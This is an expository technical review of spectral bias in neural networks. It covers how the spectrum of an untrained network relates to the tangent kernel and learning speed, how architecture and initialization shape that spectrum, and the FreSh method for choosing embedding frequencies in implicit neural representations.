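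Kania et al. and Teney et al. use magnitudes, while Dadela et al. use energies and tested both. Each image's average frequency, measured by energy, had a correlation of −0.82 with the PSNR that a medium-sized SIREN reached on it, so images with more fine detail tended to come out worse. With magnitudes, the correlation was only −0.33. But the choice made almost no difference when they used the measurement to select an embedding frequency. Medium-sized SIRENs reached 31.25 dB with energies and 31.23 dB with magnitudes.

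In two dimensions, each coefficient has two indices, the number of cycles across the picture and the number down it. Dadela and colleagues combine them using Pythagoras' theorem and round down, so a wave with 3 cycles across and 4 down has frequency 5. This is called a radial sum because it groups the coefficients into rings around frequency zero. Kania and colleagues add the two indices, which groups the coefficients along diagonals and gives the same wave a frequency of 7. Radial sums are preferable because a wave's frequency then doesn't depend on its direction, whereas diagonal sums overstate it by up to 41%.

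Keeping only the low indices in the diagonal formula also removes low-frequency waves that slant one way, because the indices run from 0 to N − 1 and these waves have one index near N. This hardly matters for an untrained network, whose random weights usually favour neither slant, but it could distort the spectrum of a photograph with strong diagonal lines.

Both sums measure how much of the output lies at a given frequency, not the strength of a single wave. A ring of radius r contains about 2πr coefficients, so the ring sums of pure noise rise with frequency even though every wave in the noise is equally strong on average. Dividing the sum by the number of coefficients in the ring gives the average strength per wave, which can be used to estimate how fast the network will learn a particular wave.

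### Cropping and averaging

Kania and colleagues choose an embedding frequency by comparing the spectrum of an untrained network's output with the spectrum of photographs. They keep only the first 64 frequencies because photographs contain noise at all frequencies, while the network's output is mostly low-frequency, so the noise would push the choice too high. If the limit is too low, the comparison leaves out real detail.

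They tested limits of 32, 64 and 128 by choosing embedding frequencies with each and training the networks. SIREN averaged 34.28, 34.59 and 34.15 dB respectively, so 64 was best on average. They conclude that the best limit depends mainly on the network's design and hardly on the images, but their results give reason to doubt this. When the limit rose from 32 to 128, SIREN's score fell from 32.13 to 30.41 dB on the Kodak collection of photographs but rose from 37.49 to 38.37 dB on chest X-rays. Each figure comes from a single random seed, but the 1.7 dB drop on Kodak is large compared with the differences between seeds in their other experiments. Trying more than one limit is therefore worthwhile for a new kind of image.

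The spectrum varies from draw to draw, so it has to be averaged. In a very wide network, the energy of a single coefficient varies by about as much as its mean, and averaging over ten draws reduces this variation to about a third of its size. The average has to be over the energies, not the outputs, because random outputs with opposite signs cancel. Kania and colleagues instead compare each of ten draws with the target and average the ten distances.

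Dividing by the total lets us compare a faint untrained output with a bright photograph, because doubling all the outputs leaves the normalised spectrum unchanged. But it also removes the overall size of the output, which affects how much of the starting error comes from the network itself, so it is a good idea to record the total before dividing.

### The spectral centroid

The spectral centroid reduces the spectrum to one number, the average frequency weighted by energy:

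centroid = Σᵣ r · E(r) / Σᵣ E(r)

where E(r) is the energy at frequency r. Here is the calculation for a spectrum with four frequencies and one coefficient at each:

| Frequency | Magnitude | Energy | Share of energy | Frequency × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total | 9 | 25 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

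The centroid is 1.6. Weighting by magnitude instead of energy, as Teney and colleagues do, would give 18/9 = 2. Keeping a constant term with magnitude 5 would double the total energy to 50 and halve the centroid to 0.8, even though the waves would be the same. Centroids are therefore comparable only if they are computed the same way.

Very different spectra can have the same centroid. A spectrum with 80% of its energy at frequency 1 and 20% at frequency 4 has a centroid of 1.6, and so does one with 40% at frequency 1 and 60% at frequency 2. Dadela and colleagues list this as a limitation of the measure. Teney and colleagues accept this limitation for random networks because the spectra they inspected always had a single peak. A target such as sin(x) + sin(10x) has more than one peak in its spectrum, so one should look at the whole spectrum.

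### Why the output carries information about learning

It is not obvious that a random output should say anything about training. The connection is exact when only the last layer is trained. Let h₁(x), h₂(x), … be the outputs of the last hidden layer for input x. The network's output is

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · hⱼ(x)

where the aⱼ are the last-layer weights. Suppose the starting rule draws them independently with mean 0 and variance s². Multiply the outputs at two inputs and average over many draws of these weights, keeping the hidden layers fixed. The products of different weights average to zero, and the square of each weight averages to s², which leaves the covariance of the output:

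average of f(x) · f(x′) = s² Σⱼ hⱼ(x) · hⱼ(x′)

Now consider training. The derivative of f(x) with respect to aⱼ is hⱼ(x). If gradient descent changes only the last layer, the tangent kernel is the sum of the products of these derivatives:

K_last(x, x′) = Σⱼ hⱼ(x) · hⱼ(x′)

This is the covariance without the factor s². A wave of one frequency, sampled at the n grid points and scaled to length 1, gives a vector v. The expected power of the output at that frequency is the average of (v·f)², which equals s²·vᵀK_last v. The wave's learning rate, as defined for the tangent kernel, is vᵀK_last v/n, so the expected power is the learning rate times s²n. This factor is the same for every frequency, so a wave with a hundredth of the power takes about 100 times as many steps to learn.

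A network with two hidden units shows why a wave's power in the untrained output and the speed at which the network learns it both depend on the square of the hidden unit's amplitude. One unit computes 3 sin(x) and the other computes sin(10x). If the last-layer weights are random with equal variance, the slow wave has on average nine times the power of the fast one. During training, the gradient on the slow unit's weight is three times as large for the same error, and each change in that weight moves the output three times as far, so the slow wave's error shrinks nine times as fast.

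This argument doesn't require a wide network, because the hidden layers stay fixed and so the kernel doesn't change during training. But the last-layer weights must start out random. If they are initialized to zero, the output is flat and its spectrum can't be used to predict what the network will learn, even though the network may learn well. If a wave is not a mode of the kernel, its power gives only its average learning rate.

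Yang and Salman tested part of this link on MNIST, CIFAR10 and three artificial datasets. They used the largest eigenvalue to calculate the largest step size at which training should remain stable, then searched for the actual limit by trial and error. When they trained only the last layer, the prediction from the output covariance was highly accurate. When they trained all layers, they used the full tangent kernel, and the prediction correlated well with the actual limit but was usually too low. The test covers only the fastest mode, so it provides little evidence about fine detail.

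### Where output and learning speed come apart

Training usually changes all the layers, which adds a term to the tangent kernel for each earlier layer. None of these terms can reduce the average learning rate of a frequency, so if the kernel stays fixed, the network will learn any frequency that is strong in its untrained output. But it may also learn a frequency that is weak in that output fairly quickly through the earlier layers.

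In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs on a circle, the output of each hidden unit is zero over half the circle and an arch over the other half. The slope jumps at each end of the arch, forming a kink. The Fourier coefficients of a function with such kinks fall as 1/k², where k is the frequency, so the power of the untrained network's output falls as 1/k⁴.

The gradient with respect to a first-layer weight is less smooth, because it is zero while the unit is off and jumps to another value when the unit switches on. The coefficients of a function with such jumps fall only as 1/k, so their squares fall as 1/k². At high frequencies this first-layer term is much larger than the last-layer term, so the learning rate of the whole network falls as 1/k².

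Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give formulas for both terms in a network without bias terms. On the circle, for even frequencies, the last-layer rate works out as proportional to 2/(k² − 1)² and the rate for both layers together as (k² + 3)/(k² − 1)², with the same constant in front. The predicted numbers of training steps, relative to frequency 2, are:

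| Frequency | Predicted from output power | Predicted from the full tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 25 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1,089 | 74 |
| 20 | 17,689 | 307 |

In both predictions, the network learns lower frequencies first, but the predicted speeds differ by a factor of 15 at frequency 10 and 58 at frequency 20. The learning times that Basri and colleagues measured on the circle support the full kernel, since they grew roughly as k² even in networks with five and ten hidden layers. Someone who read learning times directly from the output spectrum would greatly overestimate how long fine detail takes to learn.

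Adding layers doesn't close the gap, because *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) proves that very wide ReLU networks have the same two rates of decay at any fixed depth. For inputs on a sphere in d-dimensional space, the output power falls as k^(−d−2) and the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel fall as k^(−d). The two always differ by a factor of k², which suggests multiplying the power of each wave by k² before comparing learning speeds in ReLU networks. Between frequencies 10 and 20 in the table, the corrected output power predicts a ratio of 4.06 and the full kernel gives 4.15. The correction is less accurate at the lowest frequencies.

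On the circle, the typical magnitude of a wave also falls as 1/k², so magnitudes give the right growth in learning time without correction. This match is a coincidence of two-dimensional space. On an ordinary sphere, where d is 3, the magnitude falls as k^(−2.5) and the learning rate as k^(−3).

The size of the gap depends on the activation. In a sine network with one hidden layer, the derivative of sin(ω₀wx + b) with respect to w is ω₀x · cos(ω₀wx + b), which has nearly the same frequency as the unit's output. If the values of b cover a full period evenly, training the first layer speeds up learning at all frequencies by about the same factor, so the output power still predicts their relative learning speeds well. Deeper sine networks mix frequencies between layers, so this argument doesn't directly apply to them.

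### Comparing the two kernels more widely

Yang and Salman compared the output covariance with the tangent kernel for many other networks, using inputs that are each +1 or −1. Products of some of these inputs correspond to waves, and the number of inputs in a product, called its degree, corresponds to frequency. The parity function is the product of all the inputs, so it has the highest degree.

They proved that for both kernels the eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. The output and the tangent kernel therefore can't give opposite orders for two even degrees or for two odd ones, but their orders can still differ for an even degree and an odd one.

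To compare the sizes of the eigenvalues, Yang and Salman calculated each degree's share of each kernel's total. Their networks had 128 inputs, up to 128 hidden layers, and either ReLU or an S-shaped activation similar to tanh. Degrees 0 and 1 usually had a larger share in the output covariance, while higher degrees usually had a larger share in the tangent kernel. As the degree rose, the tangent kernel had the larger share in a growing proportion of networks. The same tendency appears on the circle, where judging by the output leads to an underestimate of how readily the network learns fast waves.

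They then trained networks on targets of different degrees, updating either the last layer alone or every layer, and recorded the lowest error on held-out data. Training only the last layer was clearly better only when the target was a constant. This supports the direction of the prediction, but it doesn't test the gap between 1/k⁴ and 1/k², because the experiment measured held-out error and not the number of training steps.

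The prediction also failed for some networks with the S-shaped activation. In these networks, the target's degree had a larger share in the output covariance than in the tangent kernel, yet training only the last layer never did better than training all layers. Yang and Salman describe the share as an imperfect indicator of performance and leave the discrepancy unexplained.

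## How a network's design sets its initial spectrum, and how much of it survives training

*Neural Redshift* is the broadest comparison of initial spectra across network designs. Teney and colleagues measured how the activation, depth, width, weight size and several other components change an untrained network's output, then tested whether the differences persist after training. Most common designs showed a shift towards low frequencies before any training, which the title refers to.

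They drew each weight uniformly between −s and s, where

s = α · √(6 / (n_in + n_out))

and n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. With α = 1 this is a standard starting rule, and a larger α gives larger weights. The networks had two inputs and one output, so the outputs on a 64-by-64 grid form a greyscale picture. Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of each picture in three ways:

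1. They computed the spectral centroid, weighted by magnitude.
2. They wrote the output as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wavy curves, and averaged the orders of the polynomials, weighted by their coefficients.
3. They rounded the outputs to ten levels and ran a Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which builds a dictionary of the patterns it meets. A repetitive output needs only a small dictionary.

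The three measures correlated closely. The table gives the effect of each component.

| Component | Complexity of the untrained output |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Low at every depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (relatives of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian (bell-shaped) activations | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer | No effect |
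| Larger bias terms | No effect |
| Layer normalisation | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections | Low for all activations at any depth |
| Gating | Higher, even with ReLU, and rises with depth and weight size |

### Why ReLU networks stay simple at any weight size

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, since max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z). If a network has four layers of weights and no bias terms, doubling every weight makes the output 16 times as large at every point. This doesn't change the output's shape or its normalised spectrum. In a network with bias terms, enlarging the weights has the same effect as shrinking the bias terms and then scaling up the output. Since the size of the bias terms hardly matters, the spectrum stays about the same.

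Scaling the input to a sine changes its shape, because sin(cz) oscillates c times as fast as sin(z). Depth compounds the effect. In sin(3 sin(3x)), the inner sine changes at a rate of up to 3, so the input to the outer sine changes at a rate of up to 9. A third layer of the same kind would raise this to 27. With tanh, large weights turn the S-shaped curve into a sharp step. A single tanh doesn't oscillate, but a sum of many steps at different positions fluctuates rapidly, and the next layer sharpens those fluctuations.

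Most of the other rows have similar explanations. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the sums in each layer to mean 0 and variance 1 before the activation, so doubling the weights makes no difference. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so slow variation can bypass the activations. Gating multiplies two signals, and multiplying waves with frequencies 3 and 5 produces waves with frequencies 2 and 8. Extra units have no effect on average because each one is another draw from the same distribution.

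Almost every random ReLU network that Teney and colleagues sampled had low complexity. This fits Rahaman and colleagues' finding that high frequencies need finely tuned weights, which random sampling is very unlikely to produce. However, networks with different activations produced visibly different patterns that none of the three complexity measures captured.

### A network with no preferred frequency

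Teney and colleagues built a neural network without a low-frequency bias to show that the bias is not inherent in neural networks. It has a single hidden layer of sine units with fixed input weights, one unit for each frequency on the grid. Training adjusts only the height and sideways shift of each wave. With random weights, the network's spectrum is flat and its output looks like white noise.

Teney and colleagues trained this network on 40% of the pixels of a 64-by-64 photograph of a cameraman. It fitted those pixels perfectly, but its values at the remaining pixels looked essentially random. This happened because equally strong waves of every frequency, when added together in the tangent kernel, nearly cancel for any two different pixels. A training step on one pixel therefore has almost no effect on the others, and the pixels left out of training keep their initial noise.

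Teney and colleagues' description of the network as practically useless applies only to predicting unseen pixels. A full set of waves can reproduce any picture exactly if every pixel is in the training set, as is usual for implicit neural representations. The experiment shows that a network needs a preference among frequencies to fill gaps between training points. Gradient descent did not create this preference by itself, either here or in Wang and Gu's model, which is built from waves of equal size.

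### Does initial complexity predict the trained function?

Teney and colleagues claim that each design has a preferred complexity, visible in its untrained output, and that a higher preferred complexity leads to a more complex trained function. They also claim that a design generalises best when its complexity after training is close to the target's. They don't know the exact relation between complexity before and after training, so the untrained output can at best be used to rank designs by how complex their trained functions will be, not to calculate that complexity.

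Their first test used modular arithmetic. The network received a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to decide whether dividing their sum by M left a remainder of at most M/2. As the sum rises, the pattern of correct labels repeats every M steps, so a smaller M gives the labelling rule a higher frequency. They used M = 10, 7 and 4, with four-layer networks of width 128 and five random seeds per setting.

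The ReLU network solved only the version with M = 10. It could reach perfect training accuracy on the other two but failed on new inputs. Teney and colleagues also tested tanh, Gaussian and sine networks, multiplying the input of every activation by a constant, which raises the initial complexity without changing the weights. Some of these networks solved all three versions with the right constant, and the best constant was larger for the higher-frequency rules. Some activations failed at every setting, so matching the initial complexity to the rule isn't sufficient.

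The second test was about shortcuts, which are simple features that happen to predict the label in the training data. Teney and colleagues placed a band of uniform brightness, which they call the colour, beside each MNIST digit. The target was a number from 0 to 1 proportional to the digit. In 97% of the training images, the colour matched this target, apart from some noise. They trained two-layer networks of width 64 and tested them on images in which only the digit or only the colour was informative.

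Tanh, Gaussian and sine networks with low initial complexity relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit peaked at medium initial complexity and fell at higher complexity, most sharply for sine networks. Teney and colleagues treat an accuracy of 0.5 as chance, but their "accuracy" is 1 minus the mean absolute error, and by that measure a network that always answered 0.5 would score about 0.72.

The initial complexity was informative in both tests, but changing an activation or its scale alters the tangent kernel as well as the untrained output. The tests therefore can't show whether the networks differed because simple functions are more common across their possible weight settings or because gradient descent learned some frequencies faster.

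Results on the cameraman photograph were more mixed. Tanh, Gaussian and sine networks whose untrained output contained more high frequencies also produced more of them after training. For ReLU networks, larger starting weights also changed the trained image, although they had not affected the initial complexity. Teney and colleagues suspect that large weights made training harder. This problem could not show up in the normalised spectrum, because normalising removes the overall size of the output. In a deep ReLU network, that size grows steeply with the weights.

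*Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* reports that increasing the size of the initial weights took networks from generalising well to memorising the training set with little progress on the test set. The effect was most extreme for sine activations, and for ReLU the paper attributes it to the loss function. Weight size may therefore still matter even when initial complexity is the same across weight sizes.

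Teney and colleagues then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The ReLU networks fell back to low complexity, but the tanh, Gaussian and sine networks stayed more complex than before training, so the sizes of their weights held part of what they had learned.

Teney and colleagues also examined GPT-2, a transformer language model, with random weights. For each of 1,000 draws, they gave it one random token and had it generate 100 more, choosing the most probable token each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive with the standard GELU activation, more so with ReLU, and less so with tanh and sine. Increasing the scale inside the layer normalisation made the sequences more complex. The small networks showed the same pattern, but these transformers were never trained, so the experiment provides no evidence about what a trained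 language model retains.

### Starting from high frequencies

A more direct test keeps the design fixed and changes only the function that training starts from. *How Much does Initialization Affect Generalization?* (Ramasinghe, Mac Donald and colleagues, 2023) did this with nine well-known image classifiers. An earlier version appeared in 2022 as *How You Start Matters for Generalization*.

They first trained each classifier on randomly shuffled labels. Fitting such labels requires a function that changes rapidly between similar images, so they expected this training to add high frequencies, and they checked this on low-dimensional examples. They then trained the classifier on the correct labels and compared it with one trained on the same labels from ordinary random weights. Both reached 100% accuracy on the training images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs,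 for the ordinary start and then the high-frequency start.

| Network | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 84.3 → 71.9 | 54.0 → 41.9 | 38.9 → 28.0 |
| VGG16 | 88.2 → 71.6 | 56.9 → 36.3 | 41.0 → 21.8 |
| AlexNet | 80.1 → 51.3 | 53.1 → 41.4 | 35.6 → 21.9 |
| EfficientNet | 76.8 → 61.4 | 43.2 → 26.8 | 33.4 → 18.2 |
| DenseNet | 86.7 → 80.9 | 57.8 → 46.6 | 48.9 → 28.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 82.4 → 69.0 | 52.1 → 42.0 | 43.6 → 26.7 |
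| ResNet-50 | 87.2 → 62.7 | 54.4 → 30.6 | 43.3 → 28.1 |
| SENet | 86.3 → 71.2 | 58.6 → 51.6 | 28.3 → 24.0 |
| ConvMixer | 86.7 → 49.3 | 61.2 → 26.4 | 45.4 → 27.8 |
| Average fall | 18.8 points | 16.4 points | 14.8 points |

Accuracy fell in all 27 comparisons, by between 4 and 37 points. The training accuracy gave no hint of the difference.

Having to unlearn wrong labels doesn't by itself account for the fall in accuracy. As a control, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained two of the classifiers on labels that they had swapped and then held fixed, before training them on the correct ones. ResNet-18 reached 82.9% on CIFAR10 and ConvMixer 85.3%, about the same as from an ordinary start. Ramasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that random labels may have harmed the networks in ways other than adding high frequencies. Ravichandran et al. (2023), in *Learning from Setbacks*, point out that other researchers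 have found pretraining on random labels beneficial, so the outcome must depend on the conditions.

In a smaller experiment that controlled the frequencies themselves, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained ReLU networks on samples of sin(πx) taken one unit apart. Networks that started from ordinary random weights learned sin(πx). Networks pretrained on sin(10πx) added the slow wave but kept the fast one, so their output matched the samples but oscillated wildly between them. Networks with Gaussian activations also oscillated under standard initialization, which gave them high frequencies, but they learned sin(πx) when their starting weights were small.

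Ramasinghe and colleagues explain the surviving wave with a theorem. For almost any model trained by gradient descent with very small steps, the Fourier coefficients of the output change arbitrarily slowly at high enough frequencies. The theorem doesn't give the frequency at which this begins. In the 2023 version of the paper, they call the effect "weak" spectral bias.

However, their experiment has a simpler explanation. The fast wave completes exactly five cycles between neighbouring training points, so apart from a constant it contributes nothing to the training error. Training leaves such fluctuations between the points unchanged, as in the staircase experiment of Xu and colleagues.

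### Cause or common cause

Ramasinghe and colleagues conclude that high frequencies in a network's starting function lead to poor generalisation. Teney and colleagues disagree, arguing that a network's design determines both its starting function and the solutions that gradient descent finds, so the two resemble each other without one causing the other.

Ramasinghe's and Teney's accounts support the same forecast when a network's weights are drawn from the standard initialization. They differ when the weights come from somewhere else, such as earlier training. Ramasinghe's account then implies measuring the network's actual starting function, while Teney's implies measuring the functions that networks of the same design typically produce with random weights.

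To decide between them, Teney and colleagues pretrained ReLU and tanh networks on high-frequency waves, then trained them on lower-frequency waves in another direction. The old high frequencies persisted at first, for longer in the tanh networks, but disappeared with enough training. Shuffling the pretrained weights immediately removed the high frequencies from the ReLU networks but not from the tanh networks. Teney and colleagues conclude that Ramasinghe's group stopped training too early, but they describe their own results as preliminary and give no measurements.

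The objection doesn't fit the experiment with sin(πx). Once the error at every training point is zero, the gradient is also zero, so further gradient descent changes nothing. The objection is more plausible for the classifiers, because the usual classification loss keeps falling after training accuracy reaches 100%. The old frequencies probably survive unless the new training points contradict them. If so, the starting function has a causal effect between sparse points, and Teney's result holds where the data are dense enough to correct that function.

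### Architecture or gradient descent

The wider dispute is over why trained networks find simple functions that generalise. One side attributes this to the architecture, because most settings of the weights give simple functions. The other attributes it to gradient descent, which favours some functions that fit the training data over others.

*Neural Redshift* shows that simplicity can arise without gradient descent, at least in random networks. But a random network almost never fits the training data, and those that do could be quite different from typical random networks. Separating the effect of architecture from that of gradient descent therefore requires comparing networks trained by gradient descent with randomly chosen networks that fit the same data.

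Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, made this comparison for small convolutional networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1. The smallest had about 76,000 weights, so drawing networks at random until one fits the training data would take far too long. Instead, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They estimated how many networks have each combination from the record of this steering, and took the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. The table compares this accuracy with the test accuracy from full-batch gradient descent for the smallest network.

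| Training images | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so a typical network that fits the data does generalise, and this is due to the architecture. Gradient descent improves accuracy considerably further. Pakman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows, here from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST. The trend is less clear when the methods are compared by their ratio of errors. On MNIST, the random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

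This work separates the effects of architecture from those of gradient descent more clearly than any other so far, although it covers only small networks with two-valued weights and measures accuracy instead of frequency. Architecture and gradient descent overlap as explanations of spectral bias, because the architecture and starting weights determine the tangent kernel that governs gradient descent.

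Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to find the best activation function for each task in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, a follow-up to *Neural Redshift*. They represented the activation as about 50 connected straight segments. An inner loop repeatedly trained new networks with the current activation, while an outer loop adjusted the segments to improve accuracy on held-out data.

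For image classification, the learned activations were hardly better than ReLU, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to GELU. When the networks had to give the class of the same images as a single number, the learned activations were clearly better and the trained functions were more complex. A single activation learned for 22 arithmetic and related tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy on them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Low complexity is therefore a good default for classifying images but a poor one for some other targets.

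The follow-up also has evidence that a network's design doesn't fully determine what it learns. Teney and colleagues joined MNIST digits to CIFAR10 photographs so that either half of the picture revealed the label. A ReLU network used only the digits, and its accuracy from the photographs was no better than chance. An activation function learned for the purpose shifted the network towards the photographs, but after enough training steps the network again relied mainly on the digits.

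### Gated ReLU networks

Changing the design of a ReLU network can also remove most of its preference for low frequencies. In a one-dimensional network, an ordinary ReLU unit, max(0, x − s), is a ramp that continues to the end of the interval, so adjusting its multiplier changes the output everywhere beyond s. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* multiplies each ramp by a gate, which is a narrow triangular window. Each multiplier then affects only a small part of the output, so neighbouring parts can move in opposite directions more easily. These gates are fixed, unlike those in *Neural Redshift*, which the network computes from its input.

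The test compared 64 ordinary ramps with 64 gated ones on a sum of ten equally tall sine waves with frequencies 1 to 10, training only the multipliers. It measured how long each wave took to reach 90% of its final height. The slowest wave to reach that point took 190,000 times as long as the fastest with ordinary ramps, and 4.5 times as long with gated ones. The comparison partly reflects what the two models can represent, because the ordinary ramps could reproduce only 58% of the height of the highest-frequency wave by the end of training.

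When gradient descent trained the ramps' slopes and positions as well, the gated network learned all ten waves within 4,250 steps. The ordinary network learned only the slowest wave in the time allowed.

Gating had the opposite effect on a second problem, in which the model had to recover the same sum of waves from its curvature. The loss for this problem compares slopes instead of heights. Higher-frequency waves have steeper slopes, so this loss speeds up their learning. With ordinary ramps, this roughly offset the preference for low frequencies, so learning times differed by a factor of only 2.2. Gated ramps had little preference to offset, so the lowest frequency became the slowest to learn. It took 11 times as long as the one learned fastest, close to the theoretical prediction of 10.5. Rescaling the training steps to compensate reduced the factor to 4.4.

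The gated model's untrained output is the same in both problems, but the order of learning differs. A forecast from the initial spectrum assumes a loss that compares heights, such as mean squared error, and needs correcting for any other loss.

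## Choosing settings by matching the initial spectrum to the target

FreSh, short for "frequency shifting", chooses a network's embedding frequency before training. Kania and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, measure the spectrum of an untrained network's output at each candidate setting, then train only the network whose spectrum is closest to the target's.

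Embedding frequencies that are too low or too high cause errors, so the best value lies in between. *SASNet* (2025) describes this for SIREN, where low values produce a blurred image and high values produce a sharper one with noise in its smooth regions.

Training doesn't find the best value by itself, even though SIREN's first-layer weights are adjustable. Kania and colleagues trained SIREN at the default setting on five images and compared the frequencies of its first-layer waves before and after training. The frequencies rose only slightly, whereas the best settings would have made them several times higher. Kania and colleagues suspect that the periodic activation is the cause. The result also helps explain why an untrained SIREN is informative, since its first layer roughly keeps its initial frequencies.

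### The procedure

To choose a setting for one image, FreSh works as follows:

1. List the candidate values. For SIREN, Kania and colleagues used the 20 values 10, 20, 30, up to 200.
2. For each candidate, draw random starting weights and evaluate the network at every pixel position.
3. Compute the normalised spectra of this output and of the target image, as described above, keeping the first 64 frequencies.
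4. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the two spectra.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new weights until there are ten distances for each candidate, and average them.
6. Train the candidate with the smallest average distance.

If the target is a single image, it is the same in all ten measurements. For a video or a set of photographs of one scene, FreSh picks a random image for each measurement, so the distances vary more. In the examples Kania and colleagues plot, the average distance changes smoothly with the embedding frequency and has one clear minimum.

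### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how much strength must move, and how far, to turn one spectrum into the other. Moving a share of 0.1 by two frequencies adds 0.2 to the total, and the distance is the smallest possible total. For spectra, it equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two spectra's running totals, counted from the lowest frequency.

Suppose the target has strengths of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at frequencies 1 to 4, and there are two candidates, A and B.

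| Spectrum | Strengths | Running totals | Differences from target | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | | |
| A | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 |

FreSh would select B for training. B's output has slightly too much strength at frequency 4, and moving 0.1 from frequency 4 to frequency 2 would make it match the target. A's output has far too much strength at frequency 1.

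The Wasserstein distance between two spectra takes into account how far apart their frequencies are. If all of the target's strength were at frequency 10, a candidate with all its strength at 11 would be at distance 1, and one with all its strength at 60 would be at distance 50. Comparing the spectra one frequency at a time would rate both candidates as equally wrong.

The Wasserstein distance also reflects differences in shape that the spectral centroid misses. In the example, the target's centroid is 2.0, A's is 1.4 and B's is 2.2, so the differences in centroid equal the Wasserstein distances. This happens whenever the running totals of the two spectra don't cross. A spectrum of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 also has a centroid of 2.0, but its distance from the target is 0.2 because its shape is different.

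### The 64-frequency cut-off

The cut-off matters because the distance measures how far strength has to move, so a little noise at very high frequencies can dominate it. Suppose 80% of a photograph's strength comes from real detail, all below frequency 64 and with an average frequency of 10, and the other 20% is noise spread evenly over frequencies 1 to 500. The centroid of the whole spectrum is about 58. Keeping only the first 64 frequencies removes most of the noise and lowers the centroid to about 10.7.

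The best cut-off differs somewhat between designs. The Fourier features design first converts positions into sines and cosines of random frequencies, whose spread is called the embedding frequency. This design averaged 33.00, 33.47 and 33.55 dB with cut-offs of 32, 64 and 128, so it benefited slightly from a higher cut-off than SIREN did. For three-dimensional scenes, Kania and colleagues used 32 for SIREN and 64 for Fourier features.

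### Whether matching is the right rule

The case for matching is mainly empirical. Tangent kernel theory supports giving more power to the frequencies that matter in the target, but it doesn't imply that the two spectra should be equal.

For example, suppose a target has 90% of its energy in a slow wave and 10% in a fast one. Suppose also that each wave's learning rate is proportional to its power in the untrained output, as when training changes only the last layer, and that changing the embedding frequency moves power between the waves without changing the total. If the output starts small, the squared error in each wave then shrinks as exp(−pτ), where p is that wave's share of the untrained output's power and τ is proportional to the number of training steps.

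| Training time τ | Remaining error, power matched to target (0.9 and 0.1) | Remaining error, equal power (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.456 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.007 |

Matching does better in a short training run because it removes the error in the large slow wave first. In a long run, almost all of the remaining error is in the fast wave, so a network with more power there does better. The best embedding frequency can therefore depend on the length of training, but FreSh gives the same value for any number of steps.

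### Results on images

Kania and colleagues tested FreSh on the first ten images from each of five collections: chest X-rays, cropped face photographs (FFHQ-1024), original uncropped face photographs (FFHQ-wild), the Kodak photographs, and paintings from WikiArt. They trained each network for 15,000 steps with Adam and averaged the results over three random seeds.

Besides SIREN and Fourier features, they tested Finer, a relative of SIREN whose sine waves oscillate faster the further their input is from zero. Finer has two settings that affect frequency, a scale like SIREN's and the range of the initial biases. For the Finer results below, they used FreSh to set the range. The table gives PSNR in decibels, first with the default setting and then with FreSh.

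| Images | SIREN | Fourier features | Finer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 37.35 → 37.99 | 36.96 → 37.77 | 38.63 → 38.51 |
| FFHQ-1024 | 37.54 → 39.11 | 35.01 → 36.81 | 40.45 → 40.31 |
| FFHQ-wild | 34.32 → 35.40 | 32.65 → 34.62 | 36.48 → 36.48 |
| Kodak | 31.60 → 31.78 | 28.84 → 30.06 | 31.40 → 31.31 |
| WikiArt | 28.45 → 28.80 | 27.15 → 28.01 | 28.57 → 28.54 |
| Average | 33.85 → 34.62 | 32.12 → 33.45 | 35.11 → 35.03 |

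FreSh improved SIREN and Fourier features on all five collections. The average gains correspond to about 16% less squared error for SIREN and 26% less for Fourier features. With FreSh, SIREN also reached about the same quality in half the training time, and Fourier features in a quarter of the time.

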